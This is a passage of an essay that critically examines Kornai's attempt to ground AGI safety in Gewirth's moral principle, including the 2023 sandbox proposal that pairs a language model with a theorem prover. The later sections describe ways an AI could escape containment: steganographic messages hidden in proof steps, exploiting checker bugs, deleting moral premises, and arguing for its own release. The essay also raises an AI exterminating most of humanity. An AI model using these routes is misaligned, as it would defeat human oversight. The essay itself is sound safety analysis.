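The contradiction depends on what "must" means. A chess player who thinks "I must protect my king" means that she will lose if she doesn't. She doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave the king alone, so she can admit without contradiction that he is allowed to attack it. A defender of Gewirth could answer that she can quit the game, whereas nobody can act without some freedom. That makes Agnes's need much more urgent, but it's hard to see how urgency would give Brian a duty.

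The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre likewise objected that needing something doesn't give a person a right to it. His criticism discouraged some people from reading Gewirth. The philosophy professor who wrote *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* once thought it was decisive, but later concluded that MacIntyre had attacked a position Gewirth didn't hold, and now thinks Gewirth was right.

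Edward Bond, another critic, objected that Agnes needs her own freedom to act but doesn't need Brian's. Beyleveld replies in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding* that the argument rests on what Agnes must accept to understand herself as an agent, not directly on her needs. In one version of his reasoning, Agnes has to think she ought to defend her freedom, which requires Brian not to interfere, so she has to think he ought to cooperate. But Brian has to think he ought to defend his own freedom, and Agnes can't sensibly demand something he could accept only by denying that he is an agent. So her demand has to leave room for his freedom, and she has to respect it.

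This argument is clever, but it has a similar gap in the middle. A chess player needs her opponent to miss the winning move, yet she doesn't think he ought to miss it. Beyleveld acknowledges that the step from one agent's commitments to another's is "highly contested".

Kai Nielsen objected more bluntly. In an essay that Kornai quotes, he wrote that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find out where. On its own this is only a hunch, though step (5) seems a good place to look for the error. Nielsen's essay appeared in *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism* (1984), a volume of criticism in which Gewirth replied to all the critics. Gewirth kept the disputed step. In a response to three other critics, he restated his view that agents must claim rights to freedom and well-being because freedom and well-being are necessary conditions of action.

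Bond also complained that Gewirth reduces evil to a logical error. Kornai welcomes this, because he wants evil to be a form of incompetence. More competent AGIs would then restrain less competent ones.

### An agent who doesn't mind

Even if the argument is sound, it may not change what someone believes or does. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a person willing to "bear the label irrational" can "skip away happily" with his old beliefs. Millard Shumaker objected that the pain of self-contradiction gives Agnes a reason to behave only if it is bad enough to deter her.

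David Enoch developed the point in 2006. Agnes might say that she doesn't care about being an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent except that she doesn't accept the principle. Beyleveld answers that an agent is anyone who voluntarily pursues purposes, so a shmagent is an agent. She also can't coherently ask for a reason to care, because only agents have any use for reasons to act.

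This is a fairly convincing reply to Enoch, but it doesn't help people who are trying to contain an AI. They need to know what the system will do, and Beyleveld makes no claim about that. He calls the view that agents can't act irrationally "ridiculous", and he observes that somebody who denies being an agent is still one. Agnes can steal the silver, whereas nobody can square the circle, whatever they believe. Gewirth could prove at most that she has made a mistake.

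Kornai acknowledges the problem, calling the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and giving the example of someone who eats cheesecake despite knowing she shouldn't. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build AGIs without internal conflicts. A computer might run processes with incompatible goals, or a process missing from its own list of running programs, which would be a machine's version of self-deception. He wants researchers to study self-deception in people and machines, but he has no method for preventing it.

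A contradiction would not stop a well-designed machine either. Engineers build databases that keep working when some of their data are inconsistent, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose their logic of obligation partly because it can handle inconsistent information. An AI that works in the real world will need the same tolerance, so it could keep running after violating the principle.

### Whether people count as agents

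An AI that accepted the principle and always acted on it might still not apply it to people. Few humans hesitate to poison termites, because they don't regard termites as agents. Kornai asks what would stop an AGI from taking the same view of humans, especially since people have often declared their enemies subhuman to deny them rights.

He suggests three remedies. People could treat one another better, since a higher intelligence has little reason to respect a species that lets its own members starve. Designers could embed the ability to recognise agents so deeply in a system that the system wouldn't want to lose it, much as few people would give up a significant part of their brain. Or somebody could prove that every rational agent ought to have this ability, though he admits it isn't clear how such a proof would go.

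The computer version makes an assumption about who is an agent but gives a machine no way of finding out. From the premise about agency, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller derive that anyone who regards herself as an agent is an agent from everyone else's point of view, and they describe this as a kind of ability to recognise other agents. But a system could accept the premise and still classify every human as an automaton.

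Kornai's own account makes agents harder to recognize. He holds that something could perform exactly the same steps as an agent without having chosen its goal. It would then be an instrument, and the argument wouldn't apply to it. He concedes that the difference may be very hard to see from the outside, though we feel it from the inside. AIs and people would have only the outside view of each other.

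### What the principle would permit

The key terms are also vague. In the computer proof, "freedom and well-being" is a single undefined property that agents can have or lack and that they need for every purpose. Kornai recommends checking which meaning the formal argument supports, but this proof supports almost any. For a machine, the property could be electricity and working memory.

Gewirth's own account is much fuller and requires more than doing no harm. Under his principle, agents must help others obtain freedom and well-being when those others can't manage alone and helping wouldn't require a comparable sacrifice. He concluded from this that there should be a welfare state, including a duty to provide work for the unemployed. An AI with the power to provide all this might conclude that it had to take over much of the economy. But Gewirth also thought the right to freedom requires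 democracy, so the AI would have to let people vote on its plans.

Gewirth gave rules for cases where rights conflict. Agents may use force against an aggressor who violates other people's rights, but no more than necessary. Kornai worries that AGIs might think it morally best to wipe out all of humanity except one family, like Noah's, and start again. An AI that regarded most of humanity as aggressors might try to justify this under Gewirth's rule. The limit on force should rule it out, but the AI itself would judge how much force was necessary.

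The principle can also forbid an action that would prevent a catastrophe. In one of Gewirth's examples, terrorists threaten to use nuclear weapons against a city unless a lawyer called Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth concludes that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists would be responsible for the deaths because their own free choice comes between his refusal and the explosion. Many people would agree with Gewirth about Abrams. But Kornai wants the principle chiefly as protection against extinction, and an AI that followed it strictly might let a blackmailer destroy the world.

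### Attila and the missing theorem

An AI that respects the principle might try to get around it by using helpers that don't. If the helper is a tool, Kornai holds its maker fully responsible. The harder case is a helper that acts for its own purposes but can't follow the argument. His example is Attila the Hun, who was highly intelligent but would probably have had no patience with modern Western philosophy.

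Kornai answers that still more capable AGIs would restrain both the helper and its master. This works only if AGIs that respect the principle have an advantage over those that don't, which he hopes to prove with a further theorem.

Kornai calls one system of reasoning "ahead" of another if it can prove more from the same assumptions. He wants to prove that if someone formalises Gewirth's argument in one system, no other system can be ahead of it without also proving the argument. An AI could then escape Gewirth's principle only by reasoning less well. Kornai calls this a "son of Lindström" theorem, after the logician Per Lindström, who showed that any logic more expressive than first-order logic lacks at least one of two useful properties.

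Nobody has proved Kornai's theorem, and it isn't clear that a useful version could be true. If being "ahead" of another system means proving everything it proves and more, the theorem is trivial, because any system ahead of one that proves Gewirth's conclusion must prove it too. This version also gives no protection. An AI could delete the moral premises from Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's file, and Isabelle would still prove all the same mathematics. That AI would not be ahead in Kornai's sense, but it would be just as good at designing a weapon.

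If "ahead" means something looser, such as proving more useful things overall, the AI could replace the moral premises with powerful new mathematical ones and get ahead without accepting the principle.

Kornai might reply that the principle has to follow from logic alone, with no premises to delete. Gewirth aimed for this too. But the only computer proof so far relies on premises about goodness, interference and agency, and somebody would have to show that these are truths of logic. Even then, a system that can prove more theorems won't necessarily win a fight. Kornai describes these ideas as speculative. He considers "the real nightmare scenario" to be a world without the theorem, in which some people join their minds to AGIs with no protection against self-deception.

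### A sandbox for theorem provers

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori took up the programme again after the release of ChatGPT, in *Safety without alignment* (2023). They argue against training AI to follow human values, partly because people disagree about those values and partly because a system that keeps improving will get better at escaping limits that others impose on it. They want safety to rest on the system's own reasoning, which should improve as the system does.

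They would combine a learning system, such as a language model, with a theorem prover. The prover would be the system's only means of acting, "so that they cannot manufacture paperclips", and verified proofs would be its only output. They would also restrict outside input, such as web pages. Developers would set the system four series of tasks inside this sandbox, from handling formulas through word problems and ordinary theorem proving to moral reasoning.

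The moral problems have no agreed answers. In one, two wealthy parents disagree about their child's schooling. One wants the best private school money can buy, and the other believes in free public education. If they split the difference, they would pay for a shoddy private school, which neither wants. The system would have to reason about cases like this and explain its thinking.

The designers would also have to decide whether reasoning or the learned drives should take priority. In people, drives often override reasoning. For example, nobody can hold their breath indefinitely, even with a good reason to. Kornai and colleagues don't claim to know which arrangement is best, so they want to experiment in a sandbox. They admit that much of the paper is still a research plan.

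The plan therefore depends on containment for as long as the experiments last, although Kornai had argued in 2014 that no physical safeguard could restrain an AGI. Kornai and colleagues intend to start with specialised systems whose abilities they can measure, which partly reconciles the two positions. But containment would have to work until the systems found the principle so compelling that they couldn't depart from it, and nobody knows how to test for that. Verified proofs are also a channel to the outside. A system could hide a message in its choice of proof steps, as Lampson's confined program hid one in a bill, or exploit a bug in the proof checker.

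Developers have gone ahead without the sandbox. The third series of tasks ends with cutting-edge problems in theorem proving. The AI systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 had already reached that level. Companies also routinely give AI models tools other than theorem provers.

The principle would also protect any AI that counts as an agent. Gewirth considers freedom a precondition of action, and containment takes most of it away. *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings* draws on Gewirth to discuss whether the law should recognise rights for new kinds of beings. Kornai and colleagues themselves think it unethical to treat AI as a slave. They defend close monitoring by comparing it to a baby monitor, and they would give an AI privacy once it could argue convincingly for having it. They also want an ethics board as soon as a system can feel pain.

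Gewirth's principle allows people to restrain an agent to prevent it from violating others' rights, so an AI's keepers could justify confining it if they had good reason to expect harm. But an AI that had done nothing wrong could use the same principle to argue for its release.
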